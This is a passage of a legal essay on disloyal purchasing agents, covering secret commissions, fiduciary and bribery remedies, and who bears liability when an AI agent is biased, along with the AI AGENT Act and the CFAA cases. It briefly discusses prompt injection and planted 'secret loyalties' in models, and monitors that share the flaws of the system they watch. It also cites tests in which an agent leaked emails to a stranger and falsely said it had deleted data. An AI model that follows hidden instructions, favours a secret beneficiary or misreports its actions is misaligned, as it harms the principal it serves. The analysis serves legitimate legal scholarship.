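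A director can therefore break the rule while sincerely trying to help the company. If a director of the manufacturer bought from the struggling supplier, they would have to show that the power to buy parts extended to supporting local firms. Showing that the supplier was on the approved list and the price was under $10,000 would not be enough. But many real decisions mix proper and improper purposes, which makes a breach harder to prove than in this example.

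Section 171(b) doesn't apply to a buyer who isn't a director, but English courts can reach much the same result by asking what the manufacturer authorised him to do.

### Did the buyer have authority to place the order?

In American law, the answer depends on what the agent could reasonably believe. According to the American Law Institute, an agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes when he acts that the principal wants him to act that way. He must base that belief on what the principal has said or done towards him. The manufacturer told the buyer that he could order from X. But the buyer could hardly have believed that the company wanted to pay an extra $200 so that he could collect $192, so he seems to have lacked actual authority.

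The result could change if the agent honestly thought X's part was better and would have ordered it without the commission. He could reasonably believe that the manufacturer wanted the order, though not that it wanted him to take the money. He would have had authority to place the order but would still have broken his duty of loyalty. Under the American test, therefore, some disloyal acts seem to fall within actual authority.

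English judges treat this limit as part of the authority itself. *Philipp v Barclays*, discussed earlier, restricts actual authority to honest acts in pursuit of the principal's interests. In *Hopkins v TL Dallas Group* (2004), the English High Court had already held that authority is granted on the implied condition that the agent will use it honestly and on the principal's behalf. A buyer who chose X for the commission did not meet that condition.

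This is hard to reconcile with the English cases on bribery. In *In re A Debtor* (1927), a moneylender had secretly paid the borrower's agent and later tried to make the borrower bankrupt. Lord Justice Scrutton held that the loan was not void from the start but voidable, meaning that it stood until the borrower chose to cancel it. If the buyer had no authority, however, one might expect that the manufacturer never had a contract with X. The manufacturer can escape the contract on either view, but if the contract is only voidable, it could lose the right to cancel by waiting too long after learning of the commission.

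The law is clearer when the outsider knew nothing about the disloyalty. Suppose an investor in X bribes the buyer, and nobody at X knows. X receives an ordinary order from someone the manufacturer has put in charge of purchasing. The buyer then has apparent authority, because the manufacturer's own conduct led X to reasonably believe that he may place the order. The manufacturer has to pay the $9,600 and seek compensation from the buyer or the investor.

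The manufacturer may find this harsh, but it chose the buyer and could have supervised him, while X could do neither. Dalley argues more generally in *A Theory of Agency Law* that the law lets principals act through agents but holds them responsible for the consequences of that choice. X would lose its protection if it had good reason to suspect the buyer. His agreeing to twice the list price without question would be such a reason, but his agreeing to a price 2% above a rival's would not.

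Apparent authority can also outlast the buyer's job. Under the American rules, an agent who loses his actual authority keeps his apparent authority for as long as outsiders can reasonably believe he is still authorized. A manufacturer that dismisses its buyer for taking bribes should therefore also tell its suppliers that he has gone.

### What the manufacturer can recover from the buyer

The manufacturer can claim the $192 from the buyer whether or not it lost anything. If the rival had quoted $9,700, the manufacturer would have saved $100 by buying from X, and the buyer would still owe the $192. English courts have applied this rule strictly since the eighteenth century, and American law also makes fiduciaries give up such gains.

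The UK Supreme Court's *FHR European Ventures LLP and others v Cedar Capital Partners LLC* (2014) concerned a much larger commission. In December 2004, investors paid €211.5 million for the company that held a long lease on the Monte Carlo Grand Hotel. Their agent, Cedar, negotiated the purchase, but had also agreed with the seller to receive €10 million when the sale went through. The trial judge found that the investors had not given informed consent to the fee, and ordered Cedar to pay them the €10 million. The remaining dispute was whether Cedar merely owed the investors that sum or had held it on trust for them, so that it was theirs from the moment Cedar received it.

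The court decided that the money belonged to the principal. If the agent goes bankrupt, the principal therefore comes ahead of the agent's unsecured creditors instead of sharing what is left with them. The principal can also follow the money into whatever the agent bought with it. If a manufacturer's buyer took $192 on each of 1,000 orders and spent the $192,000 on a flat, the manufacturer could claim the flat.

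The legal scholar Roy Goode had argued against this result because a bribe usually doesn't come from the principal's property, so making the principal its owner shrinks the agent's estate at the expense of his other creditors. Millett answered that an agent shouldn't be able to rely on his own breach of duty to keep the money, and that courts should treat him as if he had done his duty and received it for the principal. Whayman describes a further reason that persuaded the Court of Appeal in the same case, which was that Cedar's commission had intercepted the investors' chance to buy at the best price. The same reasoning applies to the buyer, since X was willing to accept $9,408 for the goods after paying him and could have offered the manufacturer that price.

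A disloyal agent may also lose his pay. In the English case *Andrews v Ramsay* (1903), estate agents who were due a £50 commission from the seller of a property secretly took £20 from the purchaser. The seller recovered both sums. American courts can also order forfeiture, but they have differed over whether the agent loses all his pay or only the part connected with his disloyalty.

### What it can recover from the supplier

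English law treats a supplier that pays a bribe as a wrongdoer in its own right. A bribe here means a payment to someone the payer knows is the other side's agent, made without the other side's informed consent. The manufacturer doesn't need to prove that X was dishonest.

*Hovenden v Millhoff* (1900) is very close to the example. A tobacco seller had paid a customer's buyers £700, or 2.5% on £28,000 of cigars and cigarettes. The jury found that the prices were fair and awarded the customer a farthing, a quarter of a penny. The Court of Appeal held that the customer could recover the £700. It reasoned that a seller who pays out 2.5% would have accepted a price 2.5% lower. Lord Justice Romer added that courts should presume the bribe influenced the agent and refuse to hear evidence about why the seller paid it.

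The lenders in *Hopcraft* asked the UK Supreme Court to abolish this form of liability, partly because it requires no proof of motive or loss. The court declined, saying that the difficulty and expense of proving how a bribe had affected a price would weaken the deterrent. Without this form of liability, victims would have to rely on equity, under which X would be liable only if it had dishonestly helped the buyer break his duty, and the manufacturer would have to prove its loss.

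The $200 overpayment is a separate claim, and the manufacturer has to prove it, most simply by producing the rival's quote. English law does not let it recover both the $200 and the $192. The judges in *Salford Corporation v Lever* (1891) thought that a principal could recover both the bribe and its full loss, but the Privy Council disagreed in *Mahesan* (1979), an appeal from Malaysia. The principal can recover either the amount of the bribe or its actual loss, and it can wait until judgment to choose. A manufacturer with the rival's quote would choose the $200, less any amount it had already recovered from the buyer. If it had recovered $192, it could claim another $8. Without the quote, it could still get the $192.

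The manufacturer could instead cancel the contract, which lawyers call rescission. It would return the part, get back its $9,600 and buy from the rival for $9,400. The common law allows this without going to court, but only if the manufacturer can return what it received, which would be difficult once the part was inside a machine. Equity's rules on returning goods are more flexible, but the judge has discretion over whether to allow cancellation. Even when it is too late to undo past purchases, the manufacturer can end a continuing contract so that it no longer applies to future ones.

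These remedies are less certain when the money goes to someone other than the agent. A payment from X to the buyer's brother may fall outside the definition of a bribe, and the manufacturer would then lose the presumptions that make the claim against X so easy. The manufacturer might still be able to cancel the contract, because English judges have allowed rescission where an agent had some other secret interest that conflicted with his duty. In a 2017 case, the Court of Appeal remarked that a secret payment is only one of many ways to deprive a principal of disinterested advice.

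### Car dealers and the limit of loyalty

All of this applies only if the buyer owes a duty of loyalty. *Hopcraft* shows that someone can offer to find a customer a good deal, take an undisclosed commission from the other side and owe no such duty.

Most people in Britain who buy a car do so on credit, and the dealer often arranges the loan. In three appeals that the UK Supreme Court heard together, lenders had paid dealers a commission that the customers either didn't know about or knew about only as a possibility. The Court of Appeal had treated the commissions as bribes or as secret profits made by a fiduciary. The Supreme Court reversed it on both points in August 2025, because the dealers had never undertaken to put their own interests aside.

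The court relied mainly on the nature of the sale. The dealer wanted to sell a car at a profit, the lender wanted to make a profitable loan, and the customer wanted an affordable car. No reasonable observer would have thought any of them was acting selflessly. The customers' lawyer suggested treating the transaction as two stages, in which the dealer first bargained with the customer over the car and then acted for the customer in looking for finance. The court found this unrealistic. If the finance fell through, the dealer might have to cut the price of the car, so its own interests were at stake until the end.

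It didn't matter that customers knew much less about loans than dealers did, or that they trusted the dealers to choose well. The court compared the dealer to a wine waiter who recommends a bottle. Diners may rely on his advice, but they don't expect him to disregard the restaurant's interests. The comparison is less convincing for one customer, Marcus Johnson, whose documents told him that the dealer would recommend the product that best met his needs. The court answered that a promise to find the best deal differs from a promise to act altruistically. Breaking a promise to find the best deal might lead to a claim for breach of contract, or for misrepresentation if the dealer never meant to keep it. Peter Watts, a scholar of agency law, calls "misrepresentation" a euphemism here, since making a promise one never means to keep is deceit.

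The dealers also lacked the power that defines an agent under the common law, which is the power to change the principal's legal position. In *Disloyal Agents*, DeMott (2007) contrasts this definition with a broader one that includes anyone who performs a service with some discretion, such as a garage mechanic or an architect. The dealers passed on information about their customers' finances, but the customers signed the loan agreements themselves. The manufacturer's buyer can commit the manufacturer to a $9,600 purchase without anyone else's signature, so he is much closer to a traditional agent.

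Other people who help the manufacturer buy parts may be harder to classify. A distributor that offers to find the manufacturer the best part, while making money on every part it sells, looks like the car dealer. A consultant who charges a fee to choose suppliers looks more like the loan broker in *Hurstanger*, who provided a separate service and did owe a duty of loyalty. Watts describes single-minded loyalty as only the law's starting point, and a contract can narrow the duty. English law lets an estate agent act for several competing sellers and keep each one's information from the others, because everyone knows that estate agents work this way.

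Johnson still won under section 140A of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which lets a court intervene when the relationship between a lender and a borrower is unfair. His lender had paid the dealer a commission equal to 25% of the loan and 55% of the total charge for credit. The documents mentioned a panel of lenders but didn't disclose that this lender had a right of first refusal on the dealer's business. Johnson hadn't read them, which counted against him, but the court noted that he was commercially unsophisticated and that the relevant statements were not prominent. It awarded him the commission with interest.

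The manufacturer isn't borrowing money, so that statute wouldn't help it. It can protect itself with a contract that requires whoever buys on its behalf to disregard their own interests and those of third parties when choosing a supplier. The UK Supreme Court accepted that such an express undertaking can create a duty of loyalty, even in a commercial relationship where a court would not otherwise find one.

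## Who answers when the agent is software?

The manufacturer could sue a human buyer for the $192, but it can't sue the AI agent. Kolt notes that the American Law Institute's rules allow only a person to be an agent, which means an individual, a government body or an organisation with legal capacity, and software is none of these. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that the law treats software as an instrument of whoever uses it, and add that it has no assets with which to pay damages. The manufacturer therefore has to bring any claim against a person or a company.

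The manufacturer still has to pay for what its agent orders. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, lets software form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. An innocent supplier could hold the manufacturer to a $9,600 order as if a human buyer had placed it. There is much less law on who has to compensate the manufacturer when the agent makes a disloyal choice.

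### When a company blames its software

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. At British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and awarded the passenger about C$650 for negligent misrepresentation.

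Desai and Riedl mention the case as a real example of software promising a price that a business doesn't want to offer. The case would help a supplier misled by the purchasing agent, since the manufacturer couldn't disown what its agent said. It would be less help to the manufacturer, which used the agent and wants compensation from the company that provided it. As a small-claims decision, it also doesn't bind other courts.

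California has turned the tribunal's main point into a statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault.

If the manufacturer sues the deployer in California, AB 316 prevents the deployer from arguing in its defence that the agent chose X by itself. The deployer can still argue that the manufacturer's own purchasing manager added the rule that favoured X, which would probably be a good defence if true. The manufacturer also needs a legal ground for its claim, such as breach of contract, because AB 316 doesn't create a new right to sue.

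Kolt describes the problem that such a statute helps to prevent. Liability for a human agent's wrongs often depends on how much control the principal had over the agent. If courts applied that rule to software, a company could reduce its liability by controlling its agents less. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who calls this a perverse incentive.

### Deterrents that don't work on software

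A manufacturer can offer a human purchasing agent a bonus for saving money, and the agent knows he could lose his job for taking a bribe. Kolt points out that software doesn't value money or freedom unless someone designs it to. Designing it that way could make matters worse, because a software agent that wanted money for itself would have a reason to take X's commission.

Monitoring is also difficult because an agent may place orders faster than people can review them. The manufacturer could use a second AI system to watch the first, but Kolt warns that the second could fail in the same ways. If both ran on the same model, they might share a preference for X.

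*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, similarly argues that agency law relies on liability because people aren't naturally loyal. Liability threatens a person's income, reputation and freedom, none of which an AI agent has to lose.

These arguments are about the software, but the companies behind it do respond to lawsuits and bad publicity. Kolt cites scholars who argue that AI producers may be highly sensitive to their reputations and could train their systems accordingly. A corporation can't go to prison either, but fines still influence the people who run it. Kolt also thinks AI agents often fail through incompetence, which incentives can't fix. A secret commission is different because someone wants the money, and the law can deter that person in the usual ways. Deterrence may therefore work better against hidden beneficiaries than against mistakes, provided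 the law can reach the right person.

### Which company is the agent?

Cheong and colleagues argue that an AI agent doesn't fit the two-party relationship of agency law, because its behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the application developer, the tool providers, and the user. None of the companies fits the legal role of agent on its own, and the user has no contract with most of them.

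Many companies also influence human agents. A financial adviser works for a firm that wants to sell its own funds, yet the adviser's legal duties are still identifiable. Cheong and colleagues reply that the firm can only instruct the adviser from outside, whereas a developer shapes the model's reasoning through training. An outsider can also influence that reasoning by planting text for the agent to read.

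In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) calls the companies that design, build and market agents "shadow principals". Their influence over an agent is persistent and extensive but incomplete, and users can't see most of it. Lee argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with these companies, and that scholars should adapt the law instead of abandoning it.

Lee's description fits a deployer that secretly tells the purchasing agent to prefer partner suppliers. The deployer directs the agent much as a principal would, although the manufacturer never agreed to share its agent. A human agent needs informed consent from both principals before serving them in the same matter. If courts applied that rule here, the secret instruction would be wrongful even if X paid nothing. The description fits less well when a corrupt employee or an outsider influences the agent, because neither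 has a lasting role in how it works.

A deployer that counts as a principal might also claim that its instructions deserve as much weight as the manufacturer's, since a principal has the right to control its agent. A simpler view is that the deployer is the agent and the software is its tool. The manufacturer delegates purchasing to the deployer, which does the work with a language model instead of staff. This restores the two-party relationship when the deployer runs the software as a service. It doesn't work when the manufacturer downloads an open-weight model and builds its own software agent, because the manufacturer is then also the deployer.

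The purchasing agent may ask another company's search agent for quotes, which adds that company to the chain. Kolt explains that a human agent normally needs the principal's consent to appoint a subagent, except in an emergency, and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. By analogy, if the search agent left out the rival's $9,400 quote because X had paid its operator, the deployer that chose the search agent would have to compensate the manufacturer.

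Kolt proposes allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Courts could consider each company's money, its ability to change the agent, and its access to information such as safety test results. These factors can point to different companies. A small deployer could quickly delete an instruction to prefer X but might be unable to pay a large award, while the developer could pay but might never have seen the instruction.

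### Could better engineering supply the loyalty?

Desai and Riedl contrast the legal definition of an agent with one from a standard computer science textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The legal definition involves a principal, an agent and usually third parties. The textbook's rational agent selects the action that it expects will maximise its performance measure. This definition doesn't mention anyone the agent works for, so whoever writes the performance measure decides whose interests count.

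Desai and Riedl want engineers to close this gap by including loyalty and conflicts of interest in alignment, the training that makes models behave as people want. They prefer this to applying agency law directly, partly because treating software like a human agent supports claims that it has human-level intelligence or even consciousness. They also rely on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. An API can enforce a spending limit but, like the permission checks described earlier, would accept the order to X.

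Training could offer more protection, and so could the explanations that Desai and Riedl want agents to give. If the agent showed the manufacturer the $9,400 quote before ordering, the manufacturer could stop the order. But the developer decides how to train the model, and the deployer decides what the agent shows its users. If either earns money from X, it has a reason to leave these protections out, so a contract or statute would have to give it a stronger reason to include them.

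Cheong and colleagues are more pessimistic about the technology. They argue that AI agents can't meet the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. For example, an agent can't reliably tell its user from a stranger. In one test they cite, an agent handed over 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone who wasn't its owner said the matter was urgent. In another, an agent said it had deleted some names from its memory, but the names were still in the text it was working with.

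They also point out that no professional standard defines a careful AI agent. Courts can compare a surgeon with other surgeons because licensing exams, malpractice cases and professional codes have established a shared idea of competence. A benchmark score shows that a model can do certain tasks, but not what a purchaser should expect of it. A court would therefore struggle to decide whether a careful purchasing agent would have noticed the missing quote.

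If X pays the deployer and the deployer's search tool lists X first, a purchasing agent may also have no information about the payment to disclose. In that case, only the deployer could tell the manufacturer about it.

These failures are good reasons not to make software a fiduciary, but weaker reasons to excuse the companies. A stockbroker who uses unreliable software to place a client's trades still owes duties to the client. Cheong and colleagues themselves look to statutes that divide duties among several businesses, such as the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 and the EU AI Act. Another of their examples, California's Talent Agencies Act, prohibits talent agents from sharing fees with employers. A similar rule for purchasing agents would ban X's commission to the deployer.

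For harm that has already happened, they suggest imposing strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, in some cases, and shifting the burden of proof to companies that hold the evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive combines strict liability with presumptions that help the injured person. It wouldn't help the manufacturer, though, because it compensates only individuals and doesn't cover purely financial losses.

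Cheong and colleagues also want companies to tell users plainly that an AI agent is not a fiduciary. This would correct a false impression, but it could protect a disloyal deployer. In the British car finance cases, the duty of loyalty depended largely on what the dealers had undertaken to do. A deployer that expressly denied any duty of loyalty could cite that denial against a customer who later discovered a commission.

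### A duty of loyalty on the companies

Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that American common law would impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers, because an agency relationship requires the principal to have direct control over the agent's actions. They therefore want Congress to create the duty by statute. It would apply only when an AI agent under a company's control acts with a user's delegated authority, and only within the delegated task. They model it on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which makes someone a fiduciary only to the extent that they perform certain functions.

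The proposed duty has four parts:

- The company would disclose referral fees and other business relationships that could influence the agent.
- It would not steer users towards its own products or its partners' in ways that materially undermine their interests.
- It would need informed consent to use data from the agent's work for anything except the user's instructions.
- It would obtain the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial transactions.

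In the purchasing agent's case, the first part would reveal X's commission. The second would probably forbid the order, since the suppliers' parts are equal and X charges $200 more, although the deployer could argue that a 2% difference isn't material. The third would stop the deployer from using the manufacturer's orders to advise X on pricing. But Genasci Smith and colleagues are concerned with consumers and would start with regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance, so a manufacturer buying parts would still have to rely on its contract.

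#### Why not just require disclosure?

Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure is useful but not enough. A disclosure rule would be simpler and would let users decide which conflicts they can accept, but it helps only people who have the time and skill to assess the conflict and can go elsewhere if they dislike the terms. Someone using an agent may never see the options it passed over, and may have let it accept a website's terms without asking. In the e-book experiment described earlier, "Sponsored" labels and a warning did little to reduce a chatbot's persuasiveness, which supports their view.

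A manufacturer should benefit more from disclosure than a shopper, because the manufacturer has purchasing staff who can compare quotes and may be able to hire a different deployer.

American law already requires some disclosure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its guidelines call for disclosure of connections that could affect an endorsement's credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues think these guidelines should in theory cover agents, but it is unclear how the FTC would apply them when an agent buys something without consulting the user. In the 2024 cases they list, the FTC pursued companies for exaggerating what their AI products could do, which is different from hiding who pays for a recommendation.

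#### What would happen to agents funded by advertising?

Scholars have argued about loyalty and advertising since at least 2015, when Jack Balkin proposed that technology companies should owe fiduciary-like duties to the people whose data they hold. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a platform can't easily be loyal to both its users and its shareholders when their interests conflict. In a passage Kolt quotes, they warn that a fiduciary with sharply opposed loyalties "teeters on the edge of contradiction".

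Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that healthcare and financial companies already manage this conflict, since their duties to patients and clients coexist with their duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. AI agents also differ from the platforms Balkin had in mind. Cheong and colleagues note that platforms serve many users with conflicting interests and rarely receive a specific task from any of them, whereas an AI agent is given one. Loyalty is easier to define when someone has asked for a part at the best price than when they are scrolling through a news feed.

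The loss of revenue is a more serious difficulty. Under the proposed duty, a company could probably still show labelled adverts beside its agent's results. It would need consent to use a customer's purchases for advertising, and it couldn't let a commission push the agent into a materially worse choice. Some companies might then start charging for agents that had been free, and many people might give up their agents instead of paying. Desai and Riedl cite a 2026 news report that only 2% of households pay for generative AI subscriptions.

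The manufacturer would do better if the deployer gave up the commission and openly charged a $192 fee for the order. The manufacturer would then buy the rival's part for $9,400 and pay $9,592 in total, $8 less than it paid X. A consumer who uses a free agent may also be unknowingly paying for it through higher prices.

#### Could an agent be too loyal?

An agent that did whatever its user wanted could help the user harm other people. Cheong and colleagues warn that undivided loyalty might lead an agent to ignore its developer's safety rules. Kolt thinks agents should serve wider interests than a single user's, and gives the example of an agent running an online business that buys products with an egregious environmental impact.

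A duty of loyalty need not require an AI agent to follow unlawful instructions, since human agents have no duty to follow them. A developer can have its model refuse to help with a crime without also having it secretly favour a supplier. Kolt's environmental example is harder because the purchases may be legal. A ban on hidden commissions wouldn't solve that problem, but it wouldn't make it worse.

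Enforcing the duty would be harder than defining it. Genasci Smith and colleagues expect private lawsuits to achieve little, because users can't see the breach and usually lose too little to make suing worthwhile. They propose that companies also report harmful incidents to the FTC. That should help with accidents, but a deployer that takes secret commissions is unlikely to report itself.

### The AI AGENT Act

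A bill in Congress would take up part of this idea. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Senate's official record lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows the bill's referral to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Genasci Smith and colleagues still called it a draft in August. Referral does not make the bill law, so it doesn't yet bind anyone.

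Warner released the June draft to collect comments before introducing the bill, and details may have changed between the two versions. According to DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, the draft would let individuals appoint "custodial user agents" to act on their behalf and in their best interests. These agents are software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* defines such platforms as services with more than 50 million monthly American users, and lists social media, e-commerce, personal finance and AI services as the sectors the draft covers.

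Much of the draft concerns access to large platforms, which would have to provide interfaces through which a customer's chosen agent could manage accounts and make transactions. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* reports that the law professor Ellen Goodman calls the draft the first federal one aimed directly at the power of AI agents. Platforms sometimes object to other companies' agents, and Amazon has sued Perplexity over one that shops on its site. With a right to use an outside agent, Amazon's customers would have an alternative to Amazon's own, which could reduce the harm from an agent with a conflict of interest even if nobody proved it disloyal.

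The draft would also regulate the agents themselves. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". Genasci Smith and colleagues quote a ban on behaviour that would "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", with the verb slightly adapted. The ban fits a deployer that takes a commission, if it covers the company as well as its software. It fits less well when an outsider gets the money and the deployer gets nothing, although the requirement to act in the user's best interests might cover that case.

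Agent providers would register with the FTC, which would keep a public list of those that meet basic privacy and security standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop standards for checking an agent's identity and registration, and for credentials that expire or that a user can withdraw. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that nothing in the draft would require companies to adopt the NIST standards, and suggest making adoption a condition of registration. Even then, registration would give little assurance about loyalty if the FTC checked only privacy and security, because a deployer could protect its customers' data and still favour X.

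The Act would probably not protect the manufacturer. The draft is about individuals who use large platforms, and a company ordering parts directly from an approved supplier is neither an individual nor on such a platform. If the manufacturer bought through a large online marketplace, its protection might depend on whether "user" includes a business.

### Who is responsible on each route?

The manufacturer may not know at first whom to blame. Cheong and colleagues point out that, without internal records, outsiders can't distinguish carelessness from a deliberate choice. Kolt mentions a possible presumption of disloyalty, under which an AI agent would have to explain how its action served the user. A court could impose the same burden on the deployer, but no general rule requires this yet. For now, the manufacturer has to work out how the influence got in before it can make a strong claim.

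The law is clearest when an employee profits privately, because the wrongdoer is a human who owes the manufacturer a duty of loyalty. The purchasing manager who added a rule favouring X has to give up the $192, and X is liable for paying a bribe. It shouldn't matter that he edited a setting instead of placing the order himself, since X paid him to misuse his position. The deployer has a good defence unless it promised to detect such changes or helped make them.

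**The deployer's or developer's commercial interest.** The deployer should be responsible if it took X's commission and told the agent to favour X. If its contract promised to find the best supplier, the manufacturer can sue for breach. If it advertised the agent as impartial, the manufacturer may also be able to sue for misrepresentation. The law is unsettled on whether the deployer owes a duty of loyalty without an express promise. The British car finance decision favours the deployer insofar as customers expect it to pursue its own profit. But the deployer's software, unlike the car dealers, can commit the customer to a purchase.

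The manufacturer may also have a bribery claim against X, but only if the deployer owes a duty of loyalty. X's secret payment can then count as a bribe, and in England the manufacturer could recover it from X without proving a loss. If the developer built in the preference, the manufacturer might have to sue the deployer for supplying a biased agent and leave the deployer to pursue the developer, because the manufacturer usually has no contract with the developer.

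**A secret loyalty.** Whoever planted the loyalty is responsible in principle, but a foreign state or an anonymous hacker may be beyond a court's reach. If the developer's management ordered it, the developer is responsible for its own decision. If one of the developer's engineers did it alone, the manufacturer could try to use *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. Cheong and colleagues argue that this rule fits AI agents badly because courts ask about human failings such as drunkenness and personal motives, but those questions do make sense for an engineer. The developer could answer that the engineer acted for private gain and therefore outside his job. The manufacturer could also argue that the developer was negligent in supervising the engineer or securing its training systems, but no settled standard defines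 how much security is enough.

Whoever wrote the hidden instruction is the obvious wrongdoer. If X wrote it, X can't claim an innocent supplier's protection, and the manufacturer has a strong case for cancelling the order. If a consultant wrote it without X's knowledge, X looks like the innocent supplier whose investor bribed a human buyer, and the manufacturer would probably have to pay X and pursue the consultant. Courts have little experience deciding whether text that misleads only software counts as misrepresentation.

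The deployer may share responsibility because companies know about prompt injection and can take precautions. Under Kolt's test, the deployer is better placed than the manufacturer to prevent the attack. A negligence claim could still fail, since courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. A contract that requires the deployer to protect the agent against hidden instructions would be a more reliable basis for a claim.

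If the model has an unintended bias toward the first supplier on the list, the manufacturer will probably bear the $200 loss unless its contract guarantees a certain quality of decision. Nobody was disloyal, and the manufacturer would struggle to prove carelessness without a professional standard. The deployer could also argue that the bias was unforeseeable, which AB 316 allows. That argument fails once the deployer's own tests have revealed the bias, and if it then keeps selling the agent as impartial, the manufacturer can accuse it of misrepresentation.

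## When does an authorised act become a fraud or a crime?

The manufacturer can recover its money through a lawsuit even if nobody committed a crime, but a conviction requires conduct that fits a defined offence. Computer-access offences depend on whether a person was allowed into a system or file, while fraud and bribery offences depend on how a person used entrusted power or information. An agent that keeps to its permissions will rarely involve anyone in an access offence, however disloyal the result, so the hidden commission mostly falls under fraud and bribery. Those offences require a guilty state of mind, but software chose X.

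### A police officer who searched for money

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation or "exceeds authorized access" to it. Courts disagreed for years about whether it covered people who were allowed to use a computer but used it for a forbidden purpose, until the Supreme Court settled the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

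Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid login to a state database of number plates. Andrew Albo, a local man secretly working with the FBI, offered him about $5,000 to look up a woman's plate and find out whether she was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car. His department allowed searches only for police work, and a jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access.

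The Supreme Court overturned the conviction by six votes to three. The CFAA defines exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". The government read "so" as covering the circumstances of the search, including its purpose. Justice Amy Coney Barrett read it as referring only to the method, meaning the use of a computer the person was allowed to access. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that people therefore exceed their access by taking information from restricted files, folders or databases, but not by looking at permitted information for a bad reason. Van Buren was entitled to see plate records, so searching them for money did not violate this statute.

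Barrett worried that, if purpose mattered, an ordinary employee who read the news on a computer reserved for business use would be committing a federal crime. Justice Clarence Thomas answered in dissent that permission to use someone's property normally depends on the purpose. A valet, for example, may take a car to park it but not for a joyride. Thomas's view is closer to how agency law treats delegated power. But a disloyal agent usually has to pay money, whereas a hacker can go to prison, which is a good reason to read the CFAA more narrowly.

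English judges had reached a similar result in *DPP v Bignell* (1997), where two police officers had an operator look up cars on the national police computer for private reasons. The House of Lords later criticised the reasoning but thought the outcome was probably right, since the operator had authority to make the search.

The order to X is clearly not an access offence under *Van Buren*, because the manufacturer gave the agent a login and let it read quotes and place orders. The same is true of a bribed purchasing manager who edits the agent's settings from an administrator account. The result could change if someone got the agent to open a folder of sealed bids that its account didn't cover. If the account did cover the folder and only a written policy forbade opening it, the answer would be uncertain, because Barrett left open whether a policy or contract can put information off limits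 or whether that takes a technical barrier. A hacker who broke into the developer's systems to plant a secret loyalty would commit an access offence by breaking in, but not through the agent's later orders.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Five years later, a federal appeals court applied the CFAA to an AI shopping agent. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no other federal appeals court had considered how the statute applies to such agents.

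Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, which has an optional Assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products to operate in its store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours. Perplexity also declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute.

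In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon accounts while the case continued. Courthouse News quotes her as finding strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. On this view, a shopper's permission isn't enough to authorise an agent to enter their account if the store forbids it.

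The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026. Its decision depended on how data travels between the companies. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. The browser on the user's computer then sends its own requests to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and concluded that the user enters Amazon's system with the Assistant's help.

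The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges read to mean a person. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that they called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it might be. The California claim failed for the same reason. That statute defines access more broadly but still applies only to a person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

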